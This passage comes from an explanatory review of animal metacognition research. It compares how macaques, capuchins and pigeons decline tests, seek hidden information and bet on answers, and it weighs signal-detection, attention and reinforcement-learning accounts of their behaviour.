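| Both, in equal numbers of trials | 70% | 82% |

Hampton's macaques usually declined the test on trials without a sample. These trials offer another way to separate memory from delay, because the monkeys have nothing to remember however long they wait. Hampton adds that the monkeys saw new images every day, so they couldn't have learned which images to avoid.

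### Checking that pigeons weigh the odds

The capuchin results did not show whether an animal that rarely declines a test simply likes to gamble. Sutton and Shettleworth tried to address this problem before testing memory, by offering their pigeons a choice between 5 pellets and a chance of 12. The birds preferred the chance of 12 when it was high and the 5 pellets when it was low.

The pigeons were therefore neither reckless nor confused about the rewards. Yet in a memory test with the same rewards, they still failed to decline after long delays when the option to decline came before the test items. This makes risk tolerance a less convincing explanation for pigeons than for capuchins. However, the pigeons could learn the odds of the gamble from experience, whereas the odds in the memory test depended partly on whether they remembered a particular sample. They might weigh odds well but be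 unable to tell when forgetting has changed them.

The pigeons' rate of declining also changed with the procedure. When the option came before the items and there was no delay, they declined about 3% of tests. In another experiment in the same study, the option appeared with the items, and they declined about 57%. A change this large would be surprising if the rate mainly reflected how often the birds had forgotten.

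Jozefowiez and colleagues describe both Inman and Shettleworth's pigeons and Sutton and Shettleworth's as declining more often after longer delays, without separating the two positions of the option to decline. But they also report that the birds were no more accurate on tests they chose than on tests they had to take. If the pigeons had been declining the tests on which they had forgotten the sample, they should have been more accurate on the tests they chose.

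### Uncertain pigeons in the sparse/dense task

In the sparse/dense task, the box stays on the screen, so pigeons have no sample to remember. Sole and colleagues found that their pigeons chose the uncertain response most often near the boundary between sparse and dense. They didn't take this as a sign of metacognition, writing that in other respects the birds didn't behave like people who are consciously uncertain, or like monkeys in comparable experiments.

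Their results also fitted a simpler explanation, a signal detection model in which each box gives the bird a noisy impression of its density. The bird responds "sparse" to low impressions, "dense" to high ones and "uncertain" to those in between, and it puts the borders between these three ranges where they bring the most reward. The middle range therefore contains the impressions for which the bird's chance of being right is below the break-even accuracy.

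A bird of this kind treats "uncertain" as the response that earns the most reward for boxes of medium density, so it does not need to judge whether it is uncertain. The capuchins in the previous section treated "middle" in much the same way. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* gives some independent support for this explanation. In every condition of that study, pigeons and rats judging uncertain stimuli placed their decision borders where they earned the most reward.

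The same mechanism should produce a chosen-forced advantage. Because the impressions are noisy, a slightly sparse box will sometimes look clearly sparse and sometimes look middling. The bird answers when the box looks clearly sparse, which is when it is more likely to be right, and declines when the box looks middling. Jozefowiez and colleagues built a similar model for the rats, with no component that represents uncertainty, and it passed both of the usual tests for metacognition. It did better than the real rats, which showed a chosen-forced advantage only on the hardest noises.

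According to Jozefowiez and colleagues, pigeons are the only species tested on such tasks that is no more accurate on chosen trials than on forced ones. This is puzzling because an animal could be more accurate on chosen trials without monitoring anything, and pigeons should show at least a small advantage if the signal detection model describes them well. The advantage may have been too small to detect, or something else, such as a habit of pecking "uncertain" now and then, may have obscured it.

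### A late advantage in pigeons

Adams and Santi had more success with pigeons in 2011, mainly because they tested them for longer. Their birds saw a light for either 2 or 8 seconds, then pecked a red or a green key to report how long it had lasted. A correct answer gave them 8 seconds of access to grain. Before the colours appeared, they could decline the test and get 4 seconds of access instead. Ten birds started, and seven learned the task well enough to continue.

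At first, the results looked like another failure. The birds were right on 80% to 90% of the tests, yet they declined 55% of them. A test earned them 6.4 to 7.2 seconds of grain on average, so they gave up at least a third of the food they could expect by declining. Smith and colleagues' warning about rewarding the uncertainty response seems to apply. The birds were also no more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones.

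Leaving out the light didn't make the birds decline more often. This is weaker evidence against uncertainty monitoring than it seems, because the birds probably treated the missing light as a very short one. When they took the test without a light, they gave the answer for a short light about 88% of the time. In most matching tasks, a missing sample leaves the animal with nothing to remember, but in a test of duration, zero seconds is much closer to 2 seconds than to 8.

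Next, Adams and Santi put a 10-second delay between the light and the choice on half of the trials. Accuracy fell to about chance after the delay, but the birds as a group declined only slightly more often, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The chosen-forced advantage appeared only after Adams and Santi removed the delay. By then, the birds had completed at least 50 sessions in which they could decline, with more than 4,000 trials in total. That isn't a very large number for this kind of research, since the capuchin Logan did several times as many in a single experiment.

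The advantage persisted in the next phase, which again mixed trials with and without a delay:

| Delay | Accuracy on chosen tests | Accuracy on forced tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 73% |
| 10 seconds | 50% | 54% |

After a 10-second delay, the birds were guessing on both kinds of test, so an advantage was unlikely. Without a delay, the 8-point difference was significant, even though only five birds contributed to it, but it was modest. If a pigeon scores 73% on forced tests because it remembers the light on some trials and guesses on the rest, it must remember the light on about 47% of trials. If it declined half of the tests, starting with those where it had forgotten the light, it would score about 97% on the others.

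Two of the birds did better than the group as a whole. Both declined far more often after the 10-second delay, and even without that delay, both eventually became more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they were forced to take. One of them declined almost every test after a long delay and took only six such tests in one phase, so its accuracy on them is very weak evidence.

Iwasaki and colleagues object that prolonged training gave the pigeons time to learn to associate long delays with declining, for example because declining after a long delay earned them more food than taking the test. But in this experiment, a bird that is right half the time gets 4 seconds of grain on average, the same as it gets for declining. It might still learn to decline because the food is more reliable, or because an error added 8 seconds to the wait for the next trial.

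The objection is strongest against the two birds that declined more after long delays. It doesn't explain why birds were more accurate on tests they chose than on forced tests when there was no delay, because those tests didn't differ in delay. The advantage also appeared for both short and long lights, so the birds can't have produced it just by declining after one of the two durations.

The pigeons may have been responding to their own attention, however. An animal might notice from its posture or general arousal that it is attentive, and learn that tests go better at such times. Hampton considers this unlikely for his macaques, because they also declined tests when there was no sample, and attention alone wouldn't account for that unless the sample itself triggered the attentive state. Adams and Santi's pigeons didn't show this pattern as a group, so inattention remains a reasonable explanation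 for their result. It would still mean that the birds had some information about their chances, though not necessarily about their memory.

Pigeons have done better in some experiments that let them ask for a hint, and Iwasaki and colleagues suspect that delayed matching takes up too much of the birds' working memory. Adams and Santi's results at least make it hard to argue that pigeons can never tell their better tests from their worse ones.

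### Two capuchins and two macaques

Fujita gave two tufted capuchins a similar memory test in 2009. After a delay, a monkey had to find the sample among nine items, but on some trials it could choose a simple key touch instead of the test. A monkey that has forgotten the sample will guess correctly only one time in nine, so it does better to decline if the safe reward is worth more than a ninth of the reward for a correct match.

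Both monkeys declined more often when their accuracy on forced tests was lower. This sets them apart from most of the capuchins in the sparse/dense task, but they may only have learned to avoid long delays. One monkey gave stronger evidence, because his accuracy fell more slowly with longer delays on the tests he chose than on the ones he had to take, and after long delays he was more accurate on the chosen tests. A rule based only on the length of the delay wouldn't produce that difference.

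Fujita then left out the sample on occasional trials, and this monkey declined those tests more often than ordinary ones. The monkey therefore passed both of the checks that make Hampton's macaque results persuasive.

In a final experiment, Fujita asked whether the monkey also knew what he remembered. On some trials, the monkey could choose to be tested on either the shape or the texture of the sample. If he could tell that he remembered its shape better than its texture, for example, he should have chosen the shape test and scored higher than when he had no choice. His accuracy was the same with or without a choice. Fujita suggested that the monkey's metamemory might work like a flag that shows how strong a memory is without giving details of its contents.

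This doesn't necessarily make the capuchin's ability inferior to that of macaques. In his 2009 review, Hampton also describes a memory flag as one way his monkeys might have known when to decline. A macaque could use a flag to accept the tests it was likely to pass, without retrieving an image of the sample or recalling when it saw it. To show that macaques have more than a flag, researchers would need to give them a choice like the one between shape and texture.

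Hampton's original results were also less uniform than later summaries suggest. Both of his macaques were more accurate overall on tests they chose to take than on tests they were forced to take, but only one was significantly more accurate on chosen tests at the longer delays. Judged by that comparison alone, one of the two macaques and one of the two capuchins would pass.

The case for macaques is still much stronger, because later experiments found the advantage in six more monkeys and in new kinds of test. Ten years after Fujita's study, Iwasaki and colleagues, including Fujita, described claims of metacognition in capuchins as rare and cited only his.

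## Looking for missing information, asking for hints and acting on confidence

How often an animal declines a trial depends on its attitude to food, waiting and risk as well as on what it knows. Other tests don't rely on declining. In some, the animal can look for missing information before it answers, or ask for a hint, usually in exchange for a smaller or less certain reward. In others, it answers first and then acts on its chances of being right, for example by betting or going to where food will appear.

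These tests help distinguish poor monitoring from a willingness to gamble. Even a capuchin that likes to gamble has good reason to look for information, because looking improves its odds without giving up the full reward. If capuchins and pigeons did as well as macaques on such tests, their earlier failures would probably reflect a reluctance to decline trials more than poor monitoring.

### Pigeons that skipped the sample

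*Information Seeking in Animals* (Roberts, McMillan and colleagues, 2012) describes a 2009 experiment in which a Canadian group led by William Roberts gave pigeons a matching test and let them choose whether to see the sample. If a pigeon pecked a triangle, it saw a red or green sample for 5 seconds and then had to pick the same colour. If it pecked a circle, it went straight to the two colours and could only guess. Seeing the sample gave it about a 90% chance of food, compared with 50% for guessing.

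At first, the pigeons chose to see the sample on about 20% of trials, and within ten sessions they almost never did. They gave up nearly half the food they could have earned, but they reached the test 5 seconds sooner. When the researchers added a 5-second wait after the circle, the birds chose the sample about half the time. With a 7.5-second wait they strongly preferred the sample, and they kept this preference when the wait returned to 5 seconds. When the researchers removed the wait, the birds went back to guessing.

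The delay-discounting formula from the capuchin experiments suggests how impatient a pigeon would have to be to skip the sample knowingly. A 90% chance of food in 5 seconds is worth 0.9/(1 + 5k), and a 50% chance of food now is worth 0.5. The two are equal when k is 0.16, so a bird should skip the sample if food about 6 seconds away is worth less than half as much to it as food now.

In another experiment, seeing the sample took only one more peck and about a second. The birds were right about 80% of the time when they saw it, yet they made the extra peck on only half the trials and didn't improve over 20 sessions. Impatience could explain this too, but k would have to be about 0.6, meaning food loses half its value in less than 2 seconds. Impatience can't explain why the birds at first chose the sample only half the time when both routes took 5 seconds.

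Zentall and Stagner found that pigeons preferred a key that led to a useful sample over one that led to a useless sample. But according to Roberts and colleagues, the preference vanished when both keys led to food equally often. Even a strong preference for the useful sample wouldn't show that pigeons monitor what they know. The bird never knows the sample before it chooses, so its ignorance doesn't vary, and it could learn that one key brings more food than the other.

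Roberts and colleagues later got pigeons to seek information by making guessing less worthwhile. The birds could peck a side key straight away, with a 50% chance of food, or first peck a centre key whose colour then showed which side key would give food. While pecking the centre key also earned food, the birds did so on 96% of trials. After it stopped earning food, the rate fell to 21%, the same as in a control group for which the colours did not show the correct side key.

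The researchers then gradually raised the number of pecks required on a side key from one to 20. Three of the five birds began to peck the centre key consistently, and the other two did so once guessing no longer saved time. The group now pecked the centre key on 87.5% of trials, compared with 30.6% for the control group, and picked the correct side key about 98% of the time. Like the capuchins that faced six choices instead of two, these pigeons behaved more sensibly when guessing became a worse option.

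Roberts and colleagues suggest that the birds may just be drawn to signals that often come before food. Pigeons can prefer such signals even when choosing them means getting less food. Gipson and colleagues gave 16 pigeons a choice between two keys. One led to food half of the time and showed at once whether food was coming. The other led to food 75% of the time but gave no such signal. Thirteen of the pigeons preferred the first key, though they couldn't use the signal to earn anything. So a pigeon that pecks for a coloured key may not realise that it lacks the answer.

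### Monkeys and covered samples

Beran and Smith (2011), in *Information Seeking by Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) and Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella)*, gave both species a similar test. A screen showed the possible answers, but a cover hid the sample. The monkey could remove the cover with a cursor before answering.

Beran and Smith report that eight macaques and seven capuchins passed, often in their first session. Roberts and colleagues write that in the same study only five of the eight macaques chose to reveal the sample, and that the capuchins had some success but did less well. The discrepancy may reflect different criteria for passing. In both accounts, the macaques did better overall because in later tests they managed information in flexible and varied ways and the capuchins did not.

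A monkey could pass the basic test by following a rule such as "remove the cover if there is one", without checking what it knows. A single session would have given it little time to learn this rule, but it might uncover things out of curiosity. The result therefore shows that capuchins look for a missing sample much more readily than pigeons do, but it doesn't quite show that they monitor their uncertainty better.

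Macaques have also passed tests that they couldn't pass by following a simple rule about covers. Subias and colleagues describe experiments in which macaques classified hidden pictures as birds, fish, flowers or people, and could uncover more of a picture before answering. They uncovered more when the part they had already seen gave them less of the information they needed. However, a monkey might do this by uncovering the picture until one answer attracted it strongly enough.

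### Tubes, cups and needless looks

Tests with hidden food need much less training because they make use of something animals do anyway (Marsh, 2019). In the original version (Call and Carpenter, 2001), an experimenter hid food in one of several tubes, sometimes in view of the ape and sometimes behind a screen. The ape could bend down and look through the tubes before choosing one. Apes looked much more often when they hadn't seen where the food went.

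Hampton, Zivin and Murray adapted the test for rhesus macaques in 2004, using four tubes. When the macaques hadn't seen the experimenter hide the food, they almost always looked, and then chose correctly 84% of the time. On the few such trials when they didn't look, they were right 22% of the time, about what guessing would give. In *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys*, 120 macaques each made one choice. Macaques whose view the experimenter had blocked tended to look into the apparatus from a place where they could check both hiding spots, which they could hardly have learned to do during a single trial.

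Response competition could still explain these results. A monkey that saw the food go into a tube has a strong urge to reach for that tube, while a monkey that didn't lacks this urge and may look around by default. If so, better food should strengthen the urge to reach and make the animal look less. Apes and Japanese macaques haven't shown this pattern when researchers varied the food. In one study, apes even looked more often for better food when they already knew where it was. Call compares this to a traveller checking again that their passport is in their bag.

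Capuchins make many more of these needless looks. Paukner, Anderson and Fujita (2006) tested five capuchins with three tubes, some transparent. Three of the monkeys chose the right tube on nearly all trials, but they looked through the transparent tubes, whose contents they could already see, as often as through the opaque ones. According to Subias and colleagues, they also looked into bent tubes that couldn't show them anything. The experimenters suggested that the monkeys may not have understood that food visible through the wall of a tube was the same food they saw from the end, in which case the needless looks would come from a misunderstanding of tubes.

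Basile and colleagues (2009) tested five capuchins with the macaque procedure, and three came to look significantly more often when they hadn't seen the food go in. In *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys*, Jordan, Allritz and colleagues (2025) report that only one of the five was selective at first and that most became selective only after training. They also note that the monkeys had practised searching a great deal before the test, which may have taught them to look whenever the tubes appeared.

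Making it harder to look is a good way to test whether an animal looks out of habit or because it doesn't know where the food is. With four tubes, a monkey that doesn't know can raise its chance of finding the food from 25% to nearly 100% by looking, while one that knows gains almost nothing. So when looking takes more effort, a monkey that keeps track of what it knows should first cut back on looking when it already knows where the food is. Subias and colleagues report that apes and macaques do this, whereas capuchins look less whether or not they were shown where the food went. This is probably the best evidence from the tube tests that capuchins are worse at monitoring what they know, although it could also mean that they didn't watch carefully or soon forgot.

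Risk tolerance doesn't explain these capuchins' needless looks, because a bold animal should look too rarely, not too often. To explain capuchins' failures on both kinds of test by their attitudes, we would have to assume that they are reckless about guessing and also don't mind wasting effort on a look. This is possible, since looking takes little effort, but it requires two assumptions about their preferences, while weak monitoring requires only one assumption to explain both failures.

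In 2015, Vining and Marsh tried a simpler task with three capuchins and little training. The monkeys chose between two cups on a transparent shelf and could look up through the shelf. At least two of the three looked less often when they had seen where the food went. They did not look less often when they could have worked it out, for example by seeing that the other cup was empty. This failure is not unique to capuchins. In *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques*, nine of ten monkeys looked more when they needed to in most conditions, but they almost never inferred where the food was by ruling out the other tubes. Subias and colleagues write that apes rarely do so either.

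Subias and colleagues take the better results with two cups as a sign that having too many places to remember may have caused some of the earlier failures. But the amount of training also changed, so this comparison can't show which change improved the results.

### Looking without knowing what to look for

Jordan and colleagues also tested whether capuchins look in the right place. In their first two experiments, nine capuchins chose among three cups, each with an upper and a lower compartment. One cup had food in both compartments, and the other two had food in only one. A monkey could stand up to see into the upper compartments or crouch to see into the lower ones through a transparent stand. The researchers hid different parts of the baiting to vary which look would help.

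In a third experiment, 16 capuchins chose among four cups, some of which had lids. Only one cup was both open and held food, and any other choice earned nothing. The monkeys could stand up to see which cups had lids and crouch to see which held food. On some trials every cup held food and the monkeys still looked, which weakens the explanation that they simply search until they see food.

The capuchins looked more when the cups were opaque or covered than when everything was visible. But in general they didn't choose the kind of look that would supply the missing information, and looking in the right place did them little good:

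| Correct choices | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33% | 33% | 25% |
| After a look that could supply what was missing | 58% | 52% | 38% |
| After other looks | 48% | 46% | 34% |

None of the differences between the last two rows was statistically significant. In the third experiment, the monkeys were right 68% of the time when they could see all the cups clearly. They should have done nearly as well after looking in the right place, if they used what they saw, but they were right only 38% of the time. Poor monitoring alone doesn't explain this, because they had already looked. They may not have taken in what they saw, or may have forgotten it before choosing.

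The monkeys might also have looked more because they were standing up to inspect something unfamiliar. They had up to eight sessions with visible cups and then one with hidden ones, so the opaque cups or covers were new to them as well as uninformative.

Jordan and colleagues conclude that capuchins can detect that something is missing without knowing what. They link this to Hampton's idea of a memory flag, which Fujita's results with capuchins had already supported.

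### Pigeons that asked for hints

In a 2013 study, Iwasaki and colleagues taught four pigeons to peck three pictures in a fixed order. The pictures changed position between trials. On half of the trials, a bird could peck an icon that revealed the next correct picture. Correct sequences always earned food when completed without a hint, but earned it 50% to 100% of the time after a hint.

Suppose the figure with hints is 75% and a bird with hints always gets the sequence right. The bird then does better to ask for help whenever its chance of completing the sequence alone is below 75%. A bird that pecks the pictures in random order without repeating one is right only one time in six, so it should ask for help with a new sequence and stop asking as it learns.

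Two of the four birds asked for more hints in early sessions with a new sequence than in later ones, and more when their accuracy without hints was lower. But the hint icon appeared together with the pictures, so response competition could explain the result.

In the 2018 study, the birds had to choose between a trial with a hint and one without before the pictures appeared. A coloured key at the start of each trial signalled whether the coming sequence was familiar or new. The birds had learned about the coloured keys and the hint option separately. Two of the four birds chose hints significantly more often before new sequences, one of them from the earliest sessions. If each bird had a 5% chance of showing this preference by luck, two or more of the four would show it only about 1.4% of the time.

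A bird might still treat the coloured key as a warning of failure. After many errors on trials that began with the key for new sequences, it could learn to expect less food on those trials and prefer the option that had led to food more often, without consulting its memory of the pictures. Researchers could test this by keeping the starting key the same while the bird masters a sequence. If the bird is monitoring its knowledge, it should stop asking for hints as it learns the sequence, even though the trial still begins with the key for new sequences.

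Macaques asked for hints in a similar way in Kornell, Son and Terrace (2007). They had to touch four photographs in order, and taking a hint reduced the reward from an M&M to a banana pellet. They asked more often with new lists, and much more often when their accuracy was low. Iwasaki and colleagues modelled their 2013 pigeon study on this one, and the objection about response competition seems to apply to both. The evidence from hints therefore isn't obviously of a better kind for macaques than for pigeons.

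Castro and Wasserman also studied information seeking in pigeons, in a task where the birds judged whether items were the same or different. Iwasaki and colleagues cite this work as a sign that pigeons can monitor what they perceive. But as in the sparse/dense task, the birds may have learned only which displays seldom lead to food.

### Acting on an answer already given

An animal that bets on an answer after giving it can't choose the bet instead of answering. Macaques do well on such tests. Kornell and colleagues trained them to choose a high-confidence or low-confidence symbol after picking the largest or smallest of nine circles, with tokens at stake. When the monkeys moved to a memory test with pictures, they immediately chose the high-confidence symbol more often after right answers than after wrong ones. The circle task can't have taught them which pictures were difficult, but in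 both tasks they might have used a cue such as how long they took to answer.

Studies of birds have had mixed results. Sutton and Shettleworth's pigeons showed no reliable sign of judging their own answers in a memory test. Nakamura and colleagues (2011) had more success with six pigeons and three bantams. Each bird picked one of four items as a match, then chose between two symbols. The risky symbol earned a reward if the match was right, and the safe one earned a reward a third of the time regardless. A guess is right a quarter of the time, so a bird that knew it was guessing would raise its chance of a reward by only about 8 percentage points by choosing the safe symbol.

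Despite this small incentive, eight of the nine birds chose the safe symbol more often after wrong answers than after right ones. Some also did so with new stimuli, which makes it less likely that they had just memorised the difficult items. They could still have learned to choose the safe symbol after a slow or hesitant answer.

In the capuchin version, T. R. Smith and colleagues (2020) used movement instead of a bet to measure confidence. Capuchins took a memory test on a computer, but the food for correct answers arrived in another room. Subias and colleagues report that the monkeys' response times and their movements before feedback indicated some ability to judge whether they had been right. In a similar test, chimpanzees lost the food if they didn't reach the dispenser in time, and they set off more often after correct answers. The capuchins' movements were less precise and flexible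 than the chimpanzees'.

This is one of the more convincing results for capuchins because the researchers compared movements after right and wrong answers. A bold capuchin might set off after nearly every answer, but boldness alone wouldn't make it move differently when it was right. Here too, the monkeys could have used their own hesitation as a cue, since a monkey that went to the dispenser only after quick answers would often be there at the right times.

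### How much depends on the kind of test

Macaques still do better than capuchins, but by much less than in the tests where declining earned nothing. Subias and colleagues rate the overall evidence as "high" for rhesus macaques and "moderate" for capuchins, bonobos and Japanese macaques. "Moderate" covers both mixed results and species tested in only one way, so the shared rating doesn't mean that capuchins and bonobos perform equally well.

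Capuchins' total failure to use the uncertainty response in some experiments therefore seems to depend heavily on the test. Their lack of flexibility, however, appears across tests: when they uncover samples on a screen, when looking into tubes becomes harder, and when they must choose where to look. Vining and Marsh suggest that capuchins can respond to missing information about the outside world, such as the location of food, but have trouble with more abstract uncertainty about an answer. That may be too strong, since one of Fujita's capuchins declined tests he was likely to fail and the capuchins in the movement study seemed to judge their own answers.

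The kind of test matters even more for pigeons. The five birds in Roberts and colleagues' later experiment mostly ignored useful information when a guess took one peck and sought it when a guess took 20. Their ability to monitor uncertainty presumably didn't change in between, so we should be wary of concluding that pigeons lack this ability from a test in which guessing was quick and fairly well rewarded.

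## What uncertainty monitoring may require

To decline the trials it would get wrong, an animal needs an internal signal that differs between those trials and the ones it would get right. This signal must be able to affect more than the answer itself. Acting on it may take working memory and attention, which the main task also uses. The animal must then choose to decline, even though declining often earns nothing. A species that fails any one of these requirements could keep answering hard trials. Some critics argue that ordinary reinforcement learning can teach an animal to decline hard trials without any monitoring.

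### A signal of difficulty

The signal is probably the easiest requirement to meet. In the signal detection model described earlier, an animal makes more mistakes when its impression of a box falls close to the boundary between sparse and dense, so the distance from the boundary indicates how likely an error is. Any animal whose accuracy falls gradually as the boxes get harder, including capuchins and pigeons, should have such a signal.

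The signal should also appear in untrained behaviour. Subias and colleagues describe three chimpanzees whose hands wavered more between touchscreen items as the tasks became harder. Capuchins that collected their food in another room moved differently after right and wrong answers. Capuchins' reluctance to decline is therefore unlikely to come from a complete lack of signal, although a weak or unreliable signal could still explain it.

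Memory tests are less clear, because the animal can't see the difficulty on the screen, so the signal has to depend on the strength of its memory. Inman and Shettleworth's pigeons, for example, may have had no such signal until they saw the test items.

### Access to the signal

A signal could shape an animal's answers without affecting anything else. To decline a trial or bet on an answer, the animal needs access to the signal, meaning that it can use the signal to guide a separate response. If access is a separate ability, researchers should be able to disrupt it without changing the animal's answers.

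Subias and colleagues report that Miyamoto and colleagues temporarily deactivated parts of the frontal cortex in macaques. The monkeys still did as well on the memory tests, but became worse at judging whether they had remembered correctly. Disrupting the upper part of the lateral prefrontal cortex similarly impaired their confidence judgments about perceptual decisions. In one of these experiments, by Cai and colleagues, the monkeys used their own response times as a cue only when this area was disrupted. Otherwise, they seem to have relied on something less observable than hesitation.

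A macaque can have access without reading the strength of its memory directly. Ferrigno and colleagues varied the contrast of the pictures in a matching test, which changed the monkeys' confidence but not their accuracy. The monkeys were apparently judging their memory partly by how the pictures looked. People make similar mistakes, so poor judgement on one kind of test doesn't rule out access in capuchins or pigeons.

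The capuchins' movements before feedback suggest that they have some access, since walking to a food dispenser is a separate action from answering. Disrupting the frontal cortex, as in the macaque experiments, would test this more directly. If capuchins have no separate process through which their answers guide their other behaviour, the disruption should not affect their movements much unless it also affects their accuracy.

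### Working memory and attention

In *Executive-attentional uncertainty responses by rhesus macaques (Macaca mulatta)*, Smith, Coutinho and colleagues (2013) tested whether declining a trial takes more mental effort than classifying it. Four macaques judged boxes as sparse or dense. They could also decline difficult trials or, in another version, classify boxes near the boundary as "middle". On some trials, the monkeys also had to keep something in memory for a second task.

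The memory task disrupted the uncertainty response far more than the sparse, middle or dense responses. If declining were just another perceptual category, it should have been disrupted about as much as the others. The comparison with "middle" is the most useful because it involves the same difficult boxes. Smith and colleagues concluded that declining is a higher-level decision that depends particularly on working memory and attention.

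Another possible explanation is that a monkey busy with a second task neglects whatever matters least to it. In the capuchin version of this comparison, "middle" could earn food and the uncertainty response couldn't. If the same was true for the macaques, they had a stronger reason to keep using "middle" during the second task. Memory load makes people decline less often too, while they choose "middle" more often, so load doesn't suppress every third option. But this doesn't show how much the difference in rewards contributed to the macaque result.

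The result also doesn't show that capuchins and pigeons fail because they have too little working memory. If that is the reason, they should do better when the task uses less of it. Capuchins provide some support for this, since they looked for food more sensibly with two cups than with more, although their training had also changed. Iwasaki and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for pigeons, because delayed matching requires them to remember the sample while deciding whether to take the test.

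The overall pattern in capuchins doesn't fit the working-memory explanation very well. They did worst in the sparse/dense task, which puts little load on memory, yet one of Fujita's two capuchins declined the right tests when he had to remember a sample. Adams and Santi's pigeons were more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones only when there was no delay. This is weak support for the explanation, because after the delay the pigeons were at chance and had little to monitor.

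A better test would use the six-choice task, in which some capuchins decline. Researchers could add a memory task on some trials and see whether it disrupts declining more than answering, as it did in macaques. If it does, working memory could plausibly explain why capuchins generally decline so little. If it doesn't, capuchins may be declining in a simpler way than macaques do.

### Declining for nothing

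An animal may have a good signal and still find it hard to learn what the uncertainty response is for. A correct answer brings food. When declining earns nothing, it just leads to the next trial, and its only benefit is avoiding the timeout that follows a wrong answer. To learn this, the animal has to compare what happens after it declines with what happens after it answers similar trials, and many of those answers earned food.

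If capuchins struggle mainly because declining a test earns them nothing, they should do better when it earns food. Fujita's capuchins did, but five of the nine capuchins in the 2016 study used an uncertainty response that earned nothing. So capuchins don't need a reward for declining, though it may help them. The explanation works less well for pigeons, which often declined the wrong tests even when declining guaranteed them several pellets.

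But rewarding the uncertainty response makes success harder to interpret. Smith, Beran and colleagues confirmed with formal models in 2008 that the reward encourages simple associative learning, so a capuchin might decline sensibly without registering uncertainty. If the response isn't rewarded, though, a capuchin that does register uncertainty might never learn to decline.

### Reinforcement learning without monitoring

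On the associative account, an animal needs only to learn which responses are rewarded in which situations. Such a learner could keep a running estimate of the reward from each response to each kind of box. After every trial, it would move the estimate for the response it made part of the way towards the outcome, and it would usually choose the response with the highest estimate.

Suppose a pellet is worth 1, a timeout is worth −2 and declining is worth 0. If the learner is right about a clearly sparse box 90% of the time, its estimated value for answering settles at about 0.7 (0.9 minus 0.2). For a box on which it can only guess, the estimate settles at about −0.5. The learner therefore comes to answer the easy box and decline the hard one, as a macaque does. It does this by learning that answering has a negative average value for boxes of medium density, without any knowledge of its own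 uncertainty.

Researchers tried to rule this out by deferring the feedback. As Subias and colleagues explain, the monkey completes several trials before it receives the rewards and timeouts for all of them. This makes it hard to connect a particular box with a particular outcome. Couchman and colleagues found in 2010 that macaques still avoided the hardest trials. Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals*, replied that a simple reinforcement-learning model could explain this avoidance too.

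A monkey may choose the uncertainty response for a particular box without having learned from its mistakes on that box, because learning about one box can spread to similar boxes. A monkey that has learned to call sparse boxes "sparse" and dense boxes "dense" will have a weak tendency towards each answer when it sees a box halfway between them. The two tendencies may cancel out, leaving the uncertainty response as the strongest option. Jozefowiez and colleagues' model of the rats is another account of this kind.

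The associative account explains Hampton's memory tests less easily, because he used new images every day and his macaques also declined tests when no sample had been shown. Other macaques transferred the uncertainty response to new kinds of test. An associative theorist can reply that the macaques learned to decline when they noticed themselves hesitating or when a memory felt weak. But a weak memory is an internal state that predicts errors, so an animal that declines because of it is monitoring its uncertainty, even if reinforcement taught it to.

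Subias and colleagues report a consensus that low-level associative learning can't fully explain the results in primates. They add that people may also use external cues to judge what they know, so an animal's use of such cues shouldn't automatically count as evidence against metacognition. However, Beran (2019), who took part in many of the macaque and capuchin experiments, wrote that the claim that some animals are metacognitive still faces important empirical and theoretical challenges.

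### Feeling anxious about an answer

The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts that animals respond to risk but doubts that they have to think about their own minds to do so. In the version Subias and colleagues describe, an animal judges how risky an action is, or feels anxious about it, and chooses accordingly. A macaque might consider moving the cursor to "sparse", feel uneasy, and decline because declining feels better, without having to think "I don't know whether this is sparse".

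This account can explain why memory load disrupts declining. If the macaque has to consider each action before it feels uneasy about one, a second task will interfere. The account can also explain a species difference. Capuchins might feel less anxious than macaques about the same chance of a timeout, and so seem more tolerant of risk even if they estimate their chances equally well.

But the anxious macaque still needs most of the abilities already described. It must become more anxious when it is more likely to be wrong, and it must be able to act on that anxiety by declining the trial. Carruthers mainly disputes whether the animal also represents its own state of mind. The psychologist Josef Perner similarly distinguishes being in a state from knowing that one is in it. Tests that let animals decline trials do little to settle the dispute, because an animal that feels uncertain would decline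 the same trials whether or not it knows that it feels uncertain.

### The argument from species differences

The capuchins' failure has also become an argument about macaques. Smith and colleagues named *The Curious Incident of the Capuchins* after the dog in a Sherlock Holmes story that gives the detective a clue by doing nothing. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose macaques decline difficult boxes only because reinforcement has taught them that answering those boxes pays badly.
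2. Capuchins also learn by reinforcement. They learn to classify sparse and dense boxes, and to use "middle" for the boxes near the boundary.
3. Reinforcement should therefore teach capuchins to decline those boxes as well.
4. Capuchins mostly don't decline them.
5. Macaques must therefore be using something more than reinforcement learning.

Subias and colleagues note that the comparative psychologist Josep Call has also used the mix of successes and failures across species to challenge non-metacognitive explanations. Sceptics reply that species may differ in cognitive style, or that researchers may have tested them differently. The third step is the weak one, because two species can both learn by reinforcement and still learn different things from the same rewards and timeouts.

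For example, suppose two learners both value a pellet at 1, a timeout at −2 and declining at 0. One adjusts its estimates equally after good and bad outcomes. The other adjusts them three times as much after outcomes better than expected as after outcomes worse than expected. On a two-choice guess, the first learner's estimate settles at −0.5, the true average, and the second's settles at 0.25. At 0.25, a pellet is 0.75 above the estimate and a timeout is 2.25 below it, but the pellet counts three times as much, so the two balance.

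| Situation | Learns equally from good and bad outcomes | Learns more from good outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Guess between two options | −0.5, so it declines | 0.25, so it guesses |
| "Middle", when that is correct | 1, so it chooses "middle" | 1, so it chooses "middle" |
| Guess among six options | −1.5, so it declines | −0.88, so it declines |

The second learner behaves much like the capuchins. It uses "middle" correctly, doesn't decline two-choice trials, and starts declining when there are six choices. Neither learner monitors anything. There is no particular reason to think capuchins learn exactly this way, but the example shows that their failure doesn't by itself refute a reinforcement-learning explanation of the macaques' success.

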